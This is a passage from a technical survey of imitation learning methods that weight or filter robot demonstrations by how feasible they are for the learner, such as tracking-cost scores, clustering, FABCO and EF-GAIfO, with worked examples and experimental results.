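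The thresholds can determine which demonstration gets more weight. Suppose each step in the ditch example has a reward of −1, so that the jump has a return of −3 and the detour −7 (without discounting), and let σ be 2. With a feasibility score of 0.25, the jump still counts as feasible, so the detour's optimality is measured against the jump's return. That optimality is e⁻², or 0.135, which gives the detour a final weight of 0.135, lower than the jump's 0.25. If d_max is 0.75 or less, the jump's feasibility score is zero, the detour is measured against its own return, and its weight is 1.

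Cao and Sadigh tested the method with 1,000 demonstrations per task. For two simulated walking and swimming robots and a robot arm, only 1% came from a good policy with the learner's own dynamics. Half of the rest came from a poorly trained policy with those dynamics, and half from a good policy with different ones. The combined weight led to higher returns than plain GAIL or either score alone. The method's weak point is its inverse dynamics model, which is trained on random movements. These may look nothing like a skilled expert's steps, so the model can predict the wrong action for a step the learner could have made.

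### Training a policy to track the demonstrations

Cao and colleagues do without the inverse dynamics model and train a policy for the replay by reinforcement learning. Their method has six steps.

1. Set up a tracking task with the learner's own actions and dynamics. Each episode starts in the first state of a demonstration. After step t the reward is −d(sₜ, sₜᴱ), where sₜ is the learner's state, sₜᴱ is the expert's state at the same time step and d is a distance.
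2. Train one tracking policy for each expert, on all of that expert's demonstrations.
3. Let this policy attempt each demonstration ξ, and add up the discounted distances to get the tracking cost, J(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ d(sₜ, sₜᴱ), with t running from 1 to the demonstration's last step.
4. Turn the cost into a weight, w(ξ) = exp((−J(ξ) − C) / σ).
5. Give every state transition in the demonstration this weight, and draw transitions with a probability equal to their weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
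6. Run state-only GAIL (in their simulated walking and swimming tasks, GAIfO), with the expert's side of the discriminator's data drawn in this way.

The weights could also multiply the imitation loss directly. Cao and colleagues avoid this because a batch with only low weights would have a gradient close to zero, and the update would be wasted.

#### Why the score covers the whole trajectory

Cao and colleagues rejected two ways of scoring single steps, both of which would misjudge the jump in the ditch example. One of them starts the learner from every demonstrated state, including (2,0), which is in the air above the ditch. If a simulator allowed this, the step from there to (3,0) might pass. Two of the jump's three steps would then look perfect, although the learner can never reach the state where the last one starts.

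Scoring each step of a tracking run separately would give distances of 0, 1 and 2, so the final step would look twice as bad as the step where the learner got stuck. A single score for the whole demonstration avoids this problem. Cao and colleagues add that GAIL and many similar methods learn from complete trajectories, so they consider the rest of a demonstration useless if one segment is infeasible. That is too strict if the learner can rejoin the expert's path after that segment.

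The score also penalises a learner that is merely slow, because it compares states at the same time step. On the five-by-five grid where the expert moves diagonally, the learner can visit the same cells in twice as many steps. It falls further behind during the expert's four moves, and its tracking cost at a discount of 0.9 is at least 5.53, more than twice that of the impossible jump.

#### What C, σ and the discount do

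The constant C shifts all the scores. Cao and colleagues usually set it to the best total reward of any demonstration, which is minus the lowest tracking cost, so the best demonstration has a weight of 1. The shift makes the weights easier to read and prevents them from all being tiny. It doesn't affect training, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, exp(−C/σ), which cancels when step 5 divides by the sum. This holds only if C is the same for all experts. If C were set separately for each expert, every expert's best demonstration would get a weight of 1, however infeasible it was.

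The scale σ sets how fast the weight falls as the cost rises. A demonstration whose cost exceeds the lowest cost by σ has a weight of 0.37, and one whose cost exceeds it by 3σ has a weight of 0.05. When σ is very small, only the demonstration with the lowest cost counts, and as σ grows very large, the method approaches ordinary unweighted imitation.

The discount limits the influence of late steps. Once a tracking policy leaves the demonstration, it tends to drift further away, so without a discount every long infeasible demonstration would accumulate a huge penalty. The scores would then no longer distinguish demonstrations the learner can almost follow from those it cannot come close to following. Cao and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 in all their experiments and advise a lower value for agents that move far in each step.

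With a discount factor of 0.9, however, late steps barely affect the score. The distance at step 50 counts at only about half a percent of its full value. If the expert in the ditch example walked 20 more cells before the jump, the tracking cost would be 0.9²⁰ times as large, and the jump's weight would rise from 0.011 to 0.58 at a σ of 0.5. Simulated walking robots often run for 1,000 steps, so with these settings the score depends mostly on roughly the first few dozen.

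### Nine jumps and one detour

Suppose an engineer has nine demonstrations of the jump and one of the detour, which comes from a second expert that, like the learner, cannot jump. A policy that tries to track the jump can at best walk to the edge and stay there.

| Step | Expert's cell | Learner's cell | Distance | Discount | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | (1,0) | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | (2,0) | (1,0) | 1 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
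| 3 | (3,0) | (1,0) | 2 | 0.729 | 1.458 |

The total is 2.268. The learner can follow the detour exactly, so C is zero and the detour's weight is 1. With σ at 0.5, each jump has a weight of exp(−2.268/0.5), or about 0.011.

The nine jumps contain 27 transitions and the detour contains seven. Without weights, the detour supplies 7 of the 34 samples, or 21%. Weighting raises its share to 7 / (7 + 27 × 0.011), or 96%. The weighted share depends on σ, falling to 71% when σ is 1 and 29% when σ is 5.

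Weighting the demonstrations changes the state-transition distribution the learner has to match. When all the demonstrations were jumps, waiting at the edge and taking the detour had the same Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert's distribution, 0.548. Adding one unweighted detour lowers the divergence to 0.32 for taking the detour and raises it to 0.56 for waiting. After weighting, the figures are 0.009 and 0.59, so the learner can almost match the target by taking the detour.

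Without the detour in the data, the lowest cost is 2.268, so C becomes −2.268 and every jump has a weight of 1. All the transitions are again equally likely to be sampled, and the discriminator receives the same data as it would without the scores. Fixing C at zero would not help, since nine equal weights of 0.011 lead to the same samples as nine equal weights of 1.

The feasibility score is therefore relative. The demonstration that the learner can follow best gets a weight of 1, even if the learner cannot actually follow it. An engineer can check whether any demonstration is feasible by looking at the tracking cost before the shift. In this case, the best demonstration would have a cost of 2.268, while a feasible one would have a cost near zero. If every cost is high, weighting has no feasible demonstration to favor, and the engineer needs new demonstrations or a different remedy.

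### How much the weights helped

Cao and colleagues tested the method on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each task had four experts, two with dynamics similar to the learner's and two with very different dynamics. Each similar expert supplied 50 demonstrations (25 for HalfCheetah), and each dissimilar expert supplied 500. The researchers chose these proportions so that imitating all the data together would fail.

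The table shows the mean return over five training runs, with standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. For each task, the table shows the highest p-value from comparisons with all the alternatives.

| Task and what differs | GAIL | Cao and Sadigh's feasibility score | Tracking score | Highest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
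| Swimmer, joint limits | 31 ± 24 | 48 ± 39 | 74 ± 20 | 0.116, older score |
| Walker2d, foot friction | 261 ± 6 | 227 ± 24 | 3,144 ± 24 | below 0.001, GAIL |
| HalfCheetah, leg force | 2,444 ± 441 | 2,594 ± 509 | 2,831 ± 293 | 0.188, older score |
| Hopper, gravity | 3,010 ± 362 | 1,916 ± 750 | 3,330 ± 115 | 0.026, GAIL |

The tracking score has the highest mean in all four tasks, but its advantage varies widely. On Walker2d, it raises a failing return to about the level of the demonstrations, which averaged 3,098. On HalfCheetah, plain GAIL reaches 86% of the weighted result. There is no clear gain over the older score on Swimmer (p = 0.116), on HalfCheetah (p = 0.188), or in a second Walker2d experiment with a different set of frictions (p = 0.297). A method that strictly follows the expert's states did worse than GAIL on this data.

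Weighting reduces the damage from infeasible demonstrations but does not eliminate it. Returns fell for every method, including the weighted one, as Cao and colleagues added demonstrations from the dissimilar experts. The total amount of data mattered less. With a fifth of the original demonstrations, the weighted learner still reached returns of 3,138 on Walker2d and 68 on Swimmer.

The engineer also chooses the distance d. On Swimmer, the sum of absolute differences between coordinates worked about as well as straight-line distance. Cosine distance did worse because it compares only the directions of two state vectors, and their magnitudes also matter on Swimmer.

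In the bookshelf task, only five of the 48 demonstrations came from an arm limited to three joints, as the learner's was. Instead of GAIL, the method used a generative model trained on the weighted transitions to predict the gripper's next position, and a standard geometric calculation turned that position into joint movements. The weighted learner had a higher success rate and return than the alternatives, with p-values below one in a million on the real arm. Its average return there was 2,746, slightly above the demonstrations' 2,531, but with a standard deviation of 2,712. A collision subtracted 10,000 points and a success added 5,000, so a few collisions can account for that spread.

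The tracking policy adds a second round of reinforcement learning. In MuJoCo it needed about 500,000 simulated steps, compared with 70 million for the imitation that followed. Even if each of the four experts needs 500,000 steps, this adds less than 3% to the training. On the arm, tracking took 5,120 steps and imitation took 25,600, so the addition was 20%. Cao and colleagues call the extra training negligible, which is fair in a simulator but less so if the steps have to run on a physical robot.

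When demonstrations are expensive, the score can also help an engineer choose which expert to ask for more. Averaging the weights of each expert's demonstrations shows which expert the learner can follow best. On Swimmer, asking that expert for more led to higher returns than asking all the experts equally often, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Demonstrations from a mixture of experts

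Training one tracking policy per expert assumes that the engineer knows which expert recorded each demonstration. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*. They argue that a single policy cannot track a mixture of experts who behave differently in the same state, and that its failures then distort the scores.

This can go badly wrong in the ditch example. Suppose one policy has to track all ten demonstrations, sees only its current cell, and learns to wait at the edge because that suits the nine jumps best. Its cost is 7.55 for the detour and 2.268 for a jump. Each jump then has a weight of 1, while the detour, the only feasible demonstration, has a weight of about 0.00003.

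Qiu and colleagues sort the demonstrations into clusters. They cut two short pieces from each trajectory and train a network to give similar codes to pieces from the same trajectory and different codes to pieces from different trajectories. Trajectories with similar codes form a cluster. They train a separate GAIL learner on each cluster, with a discriminator that estimates the probability that a transition came from the learner. If this probability is high for a demonstrated transition, the learner must be able to produce that transition, so the probability is used as the transition's weight. They then train a final GAIL learner on the weighted data from all the clusters.

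If clustering separates the jumps from the detour, the infeasible steps disappear from the data. In the jump cluster, the learner waits at the edge for most of its seven steps, so an optimal discriminator outputs 0.3 for the first step and zero for the two that cross the ditch. In the detour cluster, it outputs 0.5 for every step. But the nine jumps still contribute their first step, from (0,0) to (1,0). That step now makes up 52% of the samples, while a learner on the detour takes it once in seven steps. Weighting single transitions removes the infeasible ones but can leave the others in proportions the learner cannot match.

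The experiments varied the mixture of four experts, two of them more similar to the learner than the other two. The table shows average returns for some of these mixtures, with the more similar pair first in each ratio.

| Task and ratio of demonstrations | GAIL | Cao and Sadigh's feasibility score | Tracking score | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1:1:1:1 | 2,926 | 1,547 | 2,947 | 3,259 |
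| Hopper, 1:1:25:25 | 1,083 | 908 | 1,040 | 3,113 |
| Walker2d, 1:2:2:2 | 318 | 1,688 | 283 | 2,077 |
| HalfCheetah, 2:2:1:1 | 2,389 | 2,031 | 404 | 3,008 |

Qiu and colleagues' method had the highest average on all 14 mixtures, and weighting by the tracking score did worse than plain GAIL on ten. Some of those ten differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the HalfCheetah difference is not. There, the learner had full strength in both legs while each expert had one weakened leg, so in principle the learner could reproduce every demonstrated step by pushing less hard. The low scores must have come from a tracking policy that failed to learn, and the tracking-based method treated that failure as infeasibility.

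Clustering requires one GAIL run per cluster. Qiu and colleagues used five clusters for the MuJoCo robots and ten for a driving task and a robot arm, and found that too few clusters made the results worse and less stable. They acknowledge that hundreds or thousands of clusters may be impractical, although the runs can proceed in parallel. The trained networks can also score new demonstrations without further training.

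### Filtering human motion for humanoid robots

The largest application of the tracking idea is in humanoid robotics, where the experts are people and the demonstrations are recordings of their movements. Engineers first retarget each recording, translating the person's poses into poses for the robot's body. Each pose may fit the robot's joints, but the robot may still be unable to perform the whole movement because it is heavier, weaker or slower than the person.

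He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*, wanted a person to control a full-sized humanoid through an ordinary camera. They retargeted about 10,000 motion clips, including cartwheels and steps wider than the robot's legs are long, then trained a single policy in simulation to track them all. The simulation gave the policy information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact velocity of every body part, and did not randomly vary friction or mass. They treated any clip the policy still could not follow as infeasible, which left about 8,500 clips.

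This is Cao and colleagues' score with a cut-off instead of the smooth weight. The design also differs in that the humanoid policy receives the next frame of the clip as an input. This resolves Qiu and colleagues' objection, because a single policy can then respond differently to a kick and a bow that start from the same pose.

He and colleagues then trained the controller for the real robot twice, with and without the filter, and tested both versions in simulation on all 10,000 clips. A trial failed if the average distance between the robot's body parts and their targets ever exceeded half a metre. The filter raised the success rate from 67.9% to 72.5%, even though the test set still contained the discarded clips. The policy that did the filtering, which had extra information, succeeded on 85.5% of clips. He and colleagues suggest that training without the filter wastes effort on motions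 the controller can never perform.

A smaller data set is not better in itself, however. Training on a random tenth of the clean clips lowered the success rate by 11 points, to 61.3%. That loss is more than twice the filter's gain, so a filter that is too strict can easily do more harm than good.

Ji, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ExBody2*, looked for the best tracking-error cut-off for filtering clips. They trained a first tracking policy on every clip and ranked the clips by the tracking error of the lower body alone, because balance depends mostly on the legs and ignoring the arms keeps a wide range of gestures in the data. They then trained a new policy for each of several cut-offs and tested each policy on the full set. A moderate cut-off consistently worked best. A strict one left only simple motions, from which the policy did not generalise, and a loose one let in too many infeasible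 clips.

Retraining for every cut-off takes a lot of computation. Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KungfuBot*, give this as a reason to filter without a tracking policy. For each frame, they estimate the point on the ground below the person's centre of mass and the centre of pressure under the feet, and count the frame as stable if the two are close together. A clip passes if its first and last frames are stable and it contains no long run of unstable frames. The test rejected four of ten clips. Xie and colleagues trained a separate policy on each clip anyway, and on the rejected ones the robot lasted for at most 54% of the motion before the episode had to end. Ten clips are a small sample, and the test measures the balance of the human body, not the robot's. It therefore mainly catches errors in poses reconstructed from video, and may pass a motion that a person can perform but the robot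 cannot.

Xie and colleagues use a more tolerant reward for clips that pass but remain difficult. Many tracking methods reward each step with exp(−x/τ), where x is the tracking error and τ a tolerance. If the error is 0.2 and the tolerance 0.02, reducing the error to 0.19 raises the reward from 0.00005 to 0.00007, which is too little to learn from. With a tolerance of 0.2, the reward rises from 0.37 to 0.39. For a given error x, the reward is most sensitive to changes in the error when τ equals x. Similarly, Xie and colleagues find that the best tolerance for a whole motion is the average error of the best policy. Nobody knows this error in advance, so they start with a large tolerance and lower it whenever the running average of the error falls below it. If the learner can follow a motion only roughly, the tolerance stops falling, so improvements still raise the reward noticeably.

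In their simulations, body parts were on average 53 millimetres from their targets on easy motions, compared with 234 for OmniH2O, which filters its clips with a tracking policy as He and colleagues do. On hard motions the distances were 290 and 446 millimetres, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference was not significant. In a separate test against four fixed tolerances, the adaptive tolerance was close to the best on every motion, while each fixed one did well on some motions and poorly on others.

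By 2026, filtering had become a routine part of preparing such data, often with several tests in a row. *LIMMT* (2026) replays every clip in a physics simulator to compute a feasibility score, then selects for variety and complexity among the clips that pass. It argues that the quality of motion data can matter more than the quantity. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) supports this with a general tracking policy trained on only about 3.5 hours of cleaned and varied motion. *SCRIPT* (2026) discards any simulated run with an average joint error of 0.15 metres or more, a much stricter limit than the half metre that He and colleagues allowed. One advantage of fixed limits over relative scores is that the engineer will notice if no clip is feasible, because the filter returns an empty data set.

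Some newer systems try to repair clips before rejecting them. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) began with 31,878 clips that had passed a first quality check. It looked for sudden jumps in the joint angles, which retargeting can introduce, and smoothed them out in 8,537 clips. It rejected the clips it could not repair, leaving 28,523. A further check removed clips in which the feet sank into the ground or had no reliable support, leaving 24,821.

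Like the HalfCheetah experiment, any filter that relies on a tracking policy cannot distinguish an impossible motion from one the policy has not yet learned. Rare, fast motions are most at risk of being dropped by mistake, which makes them even scarcer in the training data. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) points out that backflips, parkour moves and rapid changes of footing are already scarce in broad training sets.

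## Scoring single steps with the robot's own models and experience

Filtering demonstrations by a single overall score discards good steps along with bad ones. If an expert moves too fast for the robot for only half a second of a recording, it is better to discard just that half second. Two methods from the same research group score each step separately. FABCO uses learned models to predict whether the robot could make the step, and EF-GAIfO compares the step with those the robot has already made.

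### Predicting where an action would lead

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025) introduced FABCO, short for feasibility-aware behaviour cloning from observation, in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*. It builds on *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), which needs neither a discriminator nor a reward. In the 2018 method, an inverse dynamics model infers an action for every demonstrated step, and a policy learns to output that action in that state. The model infers an action even when the step is infeasible, and the policy learns that action as if it were correct.

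FABCO adds a forward model, which predicts the next pose from the current pose and an action. A pose consists of three position coordinates and three angles. The expert holds a gripper with the same two fingers as the robot's hand. Both models learn from the robot's own movements. In the 2025 study, these were 2,500 random trajectories that a robot arm followed over about two and a half hours.

A second version, which Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) describe in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, scores a step as follows.

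1. The inverse model takes the demonstrated poses pₜ and pₜ₊₁ and predicts an action.
2. The forward model takes pₜ and this action and predicts the next pose, p̃ₜ₊₁.
3. Each of the six components d gets a score based on the gap between the predicted and the demonstrated pose, f(t, d) = exp(−|p̃ₜ₊₁,d − pₜ₊₁,d| / σ).
4. The step's feasibility score, fₜ, is the mean of these six numbers.

Suppose the expert moves the gripper 30 millimetres to the right in one step, but the robot can move it at most 20. The inverse model predicts the fastest movement to the right, and the forward model predicts a pose 10 millimetres short of the demonstrated one. With σ at 10 millimetres, the left-right component of the pose scores e⁻¹, or 0.37. The other five components score 1, so the step's average score is (0.37 + 5) / 6, or 0.90.

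Two thresholds turn the scores into training weights. A step that scores below 0.7 gets a weight of 0, and every other step gets a weight of 1. If an episode contains ten or more low-scoring steps in a row, the whole episode gets a weight of 0.

Taking the mean makes the threshold for single steps lenient. A step that is impossible in one component and perfect in the other five still scores at least 5/6, or 0.83, so it stays in the training data. The 2025 version puts the whole gap into one exponential and uses the result directly as the weight, so a large error in one component alone brings the weight close to zero.

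Dropping single steps can help in the ditch example, which has nine jumps and one detour. Suppose the score is the mean over the two coordinates, with σ at 0.5. All ten demonstrations begin with the step from (0,0) to (1,0), which scores 1. Nine then move right and one moves up. If the robot's random movements included walking against the edge of the ditch, the forward model predicts that a move to the right ends at (1,0), one cell short. That step scores (e⁻² + 1) / 2, or 0.57, and FABCO drops it from all nine jumps. A learner without the weights would copy the majority and get stuck, but with them the only action left to copy at the edge is the detour's move up, so the learner follows the detour to the goal.

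The nine extra copies of the first step distort a discriminator's target but do no harm here, because behaviour cloning only needs the right action in each state. But if all ten demonstrations were jumps, FABCO would leave no action to copy at (1,0). The policy would then extrapolate from other cells and probably move right again.

### Letting the expert correct the demonstration

Dropping infeasible steps shrinks the data set, so it is better if the expert stops producing them. In the 2026 study, a screen showed each finished demonstration as a path coloured by feasibility. Two motors in the handle could also vibrate during the demonstration, with a strength of 1 − fₜ, once the feasibility score fₜ fell to 0.3 or below. This warning comes late, because training already drops steps that score below 0.7.

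Fifteen participants demonstrated two tasks, first without feedback and then with it. Five got feedback from the screen, five from vibration and five from both. In one task they moved a peg from one vial to another 30 times, avoiding an obstacle and staying inside the robot's workspace. In the other they traced five laps of a circle on a table, eight times, and the main difficulty was the robot's speed limit. Takahashi and colleagues trained a separate policy on each participant's demonstrations and ran it on the real robot. The table shows how often these policies succeeded.

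| Feedback during data collection | Weighting in training | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 26.7% |
| Screen | Yes | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | Yes | 66% | 80% |
| Both | Yes | 90% | 88% |

Which single type of feedback worked better depended on the task. The screen suited the peg task, because participants could study a misplaced path and correct it in the next attempt. Vibration worked better for excessive speed, which was easier to correct immediately. However, participants who had only the vibration reported more effort and frustration on the circle task.

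Demonstrations with higher feasibility scores did not always train better policies. In the peg task, the vibration group's demonstrations scored highest, but policies trained on them succeeded less often than policies trained on the other two feedback groups' demonstrations. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to greater variation between the vibration group's movements.

### How much of the gain comes from weighting

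The first row of the table lacks both feedback and weighting, so the table alone can't show which of them helped. To find out, Takahashi and colleagues used the demonstrations recorded with both kinds of feedback to train policies with and without the weights.

| Demonstrations used | Peg, no weighting | Peg, weighting | Circle, no weighting | Circle, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 90% | 88% | 88% |
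| First half | 32% | 76% | 36% | 64% |

With all the demonstrations, weighting made almost no difference to the success rate, although the robot's path stayed closer to the demonstrated one. The weights therefore explain little of the rise from 0% to 90% on the peg task. With only the first half, weighting raised the success rate by 44 and 28 percentage points. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that weighting helps most when data are scarce. But the first half also contains the demonstrations that participants gave while they were still learning to use the feedback, which therefore include more infeasible steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of having less data from the effect of having worse data.

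The 2025 study did test weighting on demonstrations given without feedback, but with only four participants. Each participant demonstrated inserting a pipette into a vial 50 times with the coloured display and 50 times without it, and each resulting policy had 30 attempts at the task.

| Participant | Neither | Weighting only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
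| 2 | 86.7% | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Mean | 46.7% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

On average, feedback alone added 38 points and weighting alone added 16. The benefit of weighting varied widely between participants. Without feedback, it added 40 points for participant 3 and only three for participant 1. With feedback, only participant 4 gained much from weighting.

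Practice could also explain part of the improvement in the 2026 study, because every participant gave the demonstrations without feedback first. It is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because feasibility in the 2025 study stayed low throughout the 50 demonstrations without feedback. *ARMADA* (2024) shows the expert a virtual robot during the demonstration. When the display was removed, a robot could replay the new demonstrations more often than those from before the feedback, but less often than those recorded with it. Because some of the skill remains after the feedback ends, giving half the participants feedback first would not make the comparison fair either. A cleaner test would include a group that never gets feedback.

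### Feedback without learned models

An engineer who knows the robot's geometry can give feedback without training any models. In *FeasibleCap*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) mounted an iPhone on a handheld gripper. Sixty times a second, the phone tries to calculate joint angles that would put the robot's hand in the same pose. It checks that such angles exist, that no joint would have to turn too fast and that the arm would not hit itself. If a check fails, a virtual arm on the screen turns red and the phone vibrates.

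With this feedback, a real arm replayed all ten pick-and-place demonstrations, compared with eight of ten without it. When throwing a block into a bin, the arm succeeded six times with feedback and twice without. The remaining failures happened as the block left the gripper. The throw needs a flick of the wrist that exceeds the robot's joint speed limit for one or two frames, which is too brief for a person to react.

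The same experiment is a reason to be careful with scores for single steps. Without feedback, 83% of the frames in the pick-and-place demonstrations violated at least one limit, yet eight of the ten replays worked. The replay software capped the robot's speed, which may have made some of these movements feasible. Yin and colleagues also found that their calculation sometimes jumped between two very different arm configurations, which registers as an impossibly fast movement.

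Other systems show the expert the robot. *ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined augmented reality with vibration warnings, and novices used it to collect demonstrations that a robot could execute. In a small study for *RUMI* (2026), inexperienced participants moved more slowly when they could see a projected robot lagging behind their hand.

### When the two models agree and are both wrong

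FABCO's score depends on two models trained on the same data, so both can make the same mistake. Suppose the robot never moved more than 20 millimetres per step in the training data, and both models extrapolate in a straight line. For a demonstrated step of 30 millimetres, the inverse model predicts one and a half times the highest velocity it was trained on. The forward model then predicts that this velocity would move the robot 30 millimetres, so the step scores 1 even though the robot can't make it.

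The last layer of the networks in the 2025 study keeps every output within a fixed range, which is a partial safeguard. If that range matches the robot's limits, the inverse model cannot predict an excessive velocity, so the predicted pose differs from the demonstrated pose when a demonstration is too fast. The two also differ, for the same reason, when the demonstrated pose is outside the workspace. The safeguard does not help with an obstacle inside the workspace that the training trajectories never touched.

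In the ditch example, if the learner had never walked against the edge, both models would treat it like any other cell, and the impossible step from (1,0) to (2,0) would score 1. The next step, from (2,0) to (3,0), would probably score 1 however long the learner explored, because it can never collect data at (2,0).

*Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that predicted steps can agree with a learned model and still be inaccurate. The method trains an inverse and a forward model on recorded states without actions, then uses them to correct predicted trajectories. In one test, a simulated car had tyres that could slip, and the models combined a physics formula that ignored slipping with a learned correction for the difference. The corrected steps matched the learned forward model to within rounding error, because the method calculates them with that model, but their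 average error against the car's true dynamics was 0.37. FABCO's models are better grounded in the robot's real dynamics because their training data include its real actions, but only where there are data. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), lists limited generalisation beyond the training data as a weakness of inverse dynamics models.

Agreement between forward and backward predictions can still be informative. *Bidirectional Autoregressive Latent Diffusion for Forward and Inverse Magnetohydrodynamics* (2026) uses one network to simulate a fluid forwards and then backwards in time. An accurate model must return to its starting point, although an inaccurate one can also do so if its errors cancel. The mismatch at the starting point grew along with the true error. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) applied the same check to videos of talking faces. After calibration on half of the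 test clips, the mismatch typically predicted the error on the other half to within a factor of 1.28.

That calibration relied on clips whose true outcome was known. An engineer using FABCO can get such outcomes by having the robot attempt a sample of demonstrated steps, and then compare the results with the scores. The sample should include steps with high scores, because the errors described here give infeasible steps a score near 1.

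### Comparing demonstrations with the learner's experience

Takebayashi and colleagues' EF-GAIfO adds feasibility weights to GAIfO without using a dynamics model. It derives the weights from the state transitions that the learner produces during training. Any transition the learner has made is feasible, so a demonstrated step that resembles one is probably feasible too.

To measure the resemblance, the method trains a reconstruction model R, a network that compresses a transition z = (s, s′) into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. In the point-mass task, R compresses the four coordinates of a transition into two numbers. Training minimises the sum of ‖z − R(z)‖² over the learner's transitions only, so R should reconstruct transitions similar to these well and others badly.

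For each of the n state dimensions, the method takes the larger of the squared errors in s and s′. The reconstruction error e is the average of these values, so one badly restored state is enough to raise it. The weight is then

w = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The discriminator D learns to maximise

E_expert[w log D(s, s′)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, s′))],

where E_expert and E_learner are averages over the two agents' transitions. The learner's reward remains −log(1 − D).

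The weight multiplies the expert's share in the optimal discriminator, so D = wρ_E / (wρ_E + ρ_L) and the reward is log(1 + wρ_E / ρ_L). With the earlier shares of 6% for the expert and 2% for the learner, the reward falls from 1.39 at a weight of 1 to 0.35 at a weight of 0.14.

Takebayashi and colleagues set the two thresholds from percentiles of the demonstrations' reconstruction errors and gradually raise the percentile during training, but they do not specify how quickly. A higher threshold raises a step's weight even if the learner's behavior has not changed. With τ_low at 0.1, a step with an error of 0.4 has a weight of 0.25 when τ_high is 0.5 and 0.63 when τ_high is 0.9.

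### Results on a moving point and a four-legged robot

Takebayashi and colleagues used two versions of their point-mass task. In one, half of the 20 demonstrations were too fast. In the other, the demonstrations followed five paths, ten times each, and only two of the paths were feasible. They compared their method with GAIfO and WGAIfO, which learns weights intended to handle poor demonstrations. The table gives success rates, with standard deviations where reported.

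| Task | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, two speeds | 90 ± 30% | 20 ± 45% | 15 ± 36% |
| Point mass, five paths | 100 ± 0% | 20 ± 41% | 50 ± 50% |
| Four-legged robot, simulation, random target | 86 ± 7% | 26 ± 44% | 35 ± 18% |
| Four-legged robot, real, all targets | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Each point-mass figure comes from 20 training runs with different random seeds, each tested ten times. The large spreads are consistent with every trained policy either always succeeding or always failing. In that case, a success rate of 90 ± 30% means that 18 of the 20 runs learned the task, compared with three for GAIfO. The effective sample is then 20 runs rather than 200 trials, but the difference is still large. The spread reported for WGAIfO in the two-speed task is too wide for 20 runs with a mean of 20%, but would fit a total of five runs with one success.

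The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, had to walk to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts of the body. The learned policy chose the speed, tilt and gripper commands, while an existing controller moved the legs. In simulation, Takebayashi and colleagues trained five policies per method and tested each 100 times per target setting. EF-GAIfO's average success rate was between 84% and 88% in every setting. On the real robot, they tested each method ten times in each of four settings. WGAIfO often tilted the body so far that the gripper jammed against the ground, and GAIfO tended to misalign the gripper with the object.

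The weights themselves give a more complicated picture. The next table shows their averages in the point-mass task, where the speed limit determines exactly which demonstrations are feasible.

| Demonstrations | EF-GAIfO, iteration 100 | EF-GAIfO, iteration 3,000 | WGAIfO, iteration 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, feasible | 0.142 | 0.924 | 0.402 |
| Two speeds, infeasible | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.0001 |
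| Five paths, feasible | 0.152 | 0.721 | 0.298 |
| Five paths, infeasible | 0.0035 | 0.071 | 0.001 |

EF-GAIfO's weights for feasible demonstrations rose sharply, and the gap between them and the weights for infeasible demonstrations widened. But the infeasible weights rose proportionally faster. In the five-path task, the ratio of the average feasible weight to the average infeasible weight fell from 43 early in training to ten at the end. WGAIfO gave infeasible demonstrations even less weight but usually failed, so excluding them is not enough. The high weights on feasible demonstrations may matter more.

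The reconstruction error can also be low for a step that is nothing like the learner's experience. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) studied networks that compress and restore data in this way. If all the training points lie on a diagonal line, a simple network can perfectly restore a point far from them on the same line. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and found an image resembling none of these digits that it restored with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Such failures appeared only with some digits and random seeds.

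EF-GAIfO could fail in this way on movements that are too fast. If the learner has moved at many different speeds, a still faster step may lie on the same line as its experience, and the model may restore it well. The point-mass results suggest this was not a serious problem there. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for badly placed low-error regions before relying on such a network. For a robot, that would mean generating transitions beyond its known limits and checking that their errors are high.

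### "Not yet tried" and "impossible"

EF-GAIfO is more likely to make the opposite mistake and give low weights to steps the learner could make. At the start of training, the learner has tried very little, so the reconstruction model restores most demonstrated steps badly, including feasible ones. The resulting low weights can reduce the reward for trying the feasible steps. If the learner then doesn't try them, their reconstruction errors stay high, which keeps their weights low.

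The four-legged robot's results can't rule this out. The weights for steep body tilts fell as training progressed, and Takebayashi and colleagues interpret this as suppressing movements that are difficult for the robot. The same pattern would appear if the robot could tilt that far but no longer attempted it. FABCO has the same problem, because a feasible step unlike anything in its training data can get a low score. Training on more random movements can correct this before the expert records anything, whereas EF-GAIfO's weights influence which experience the learner collects next.

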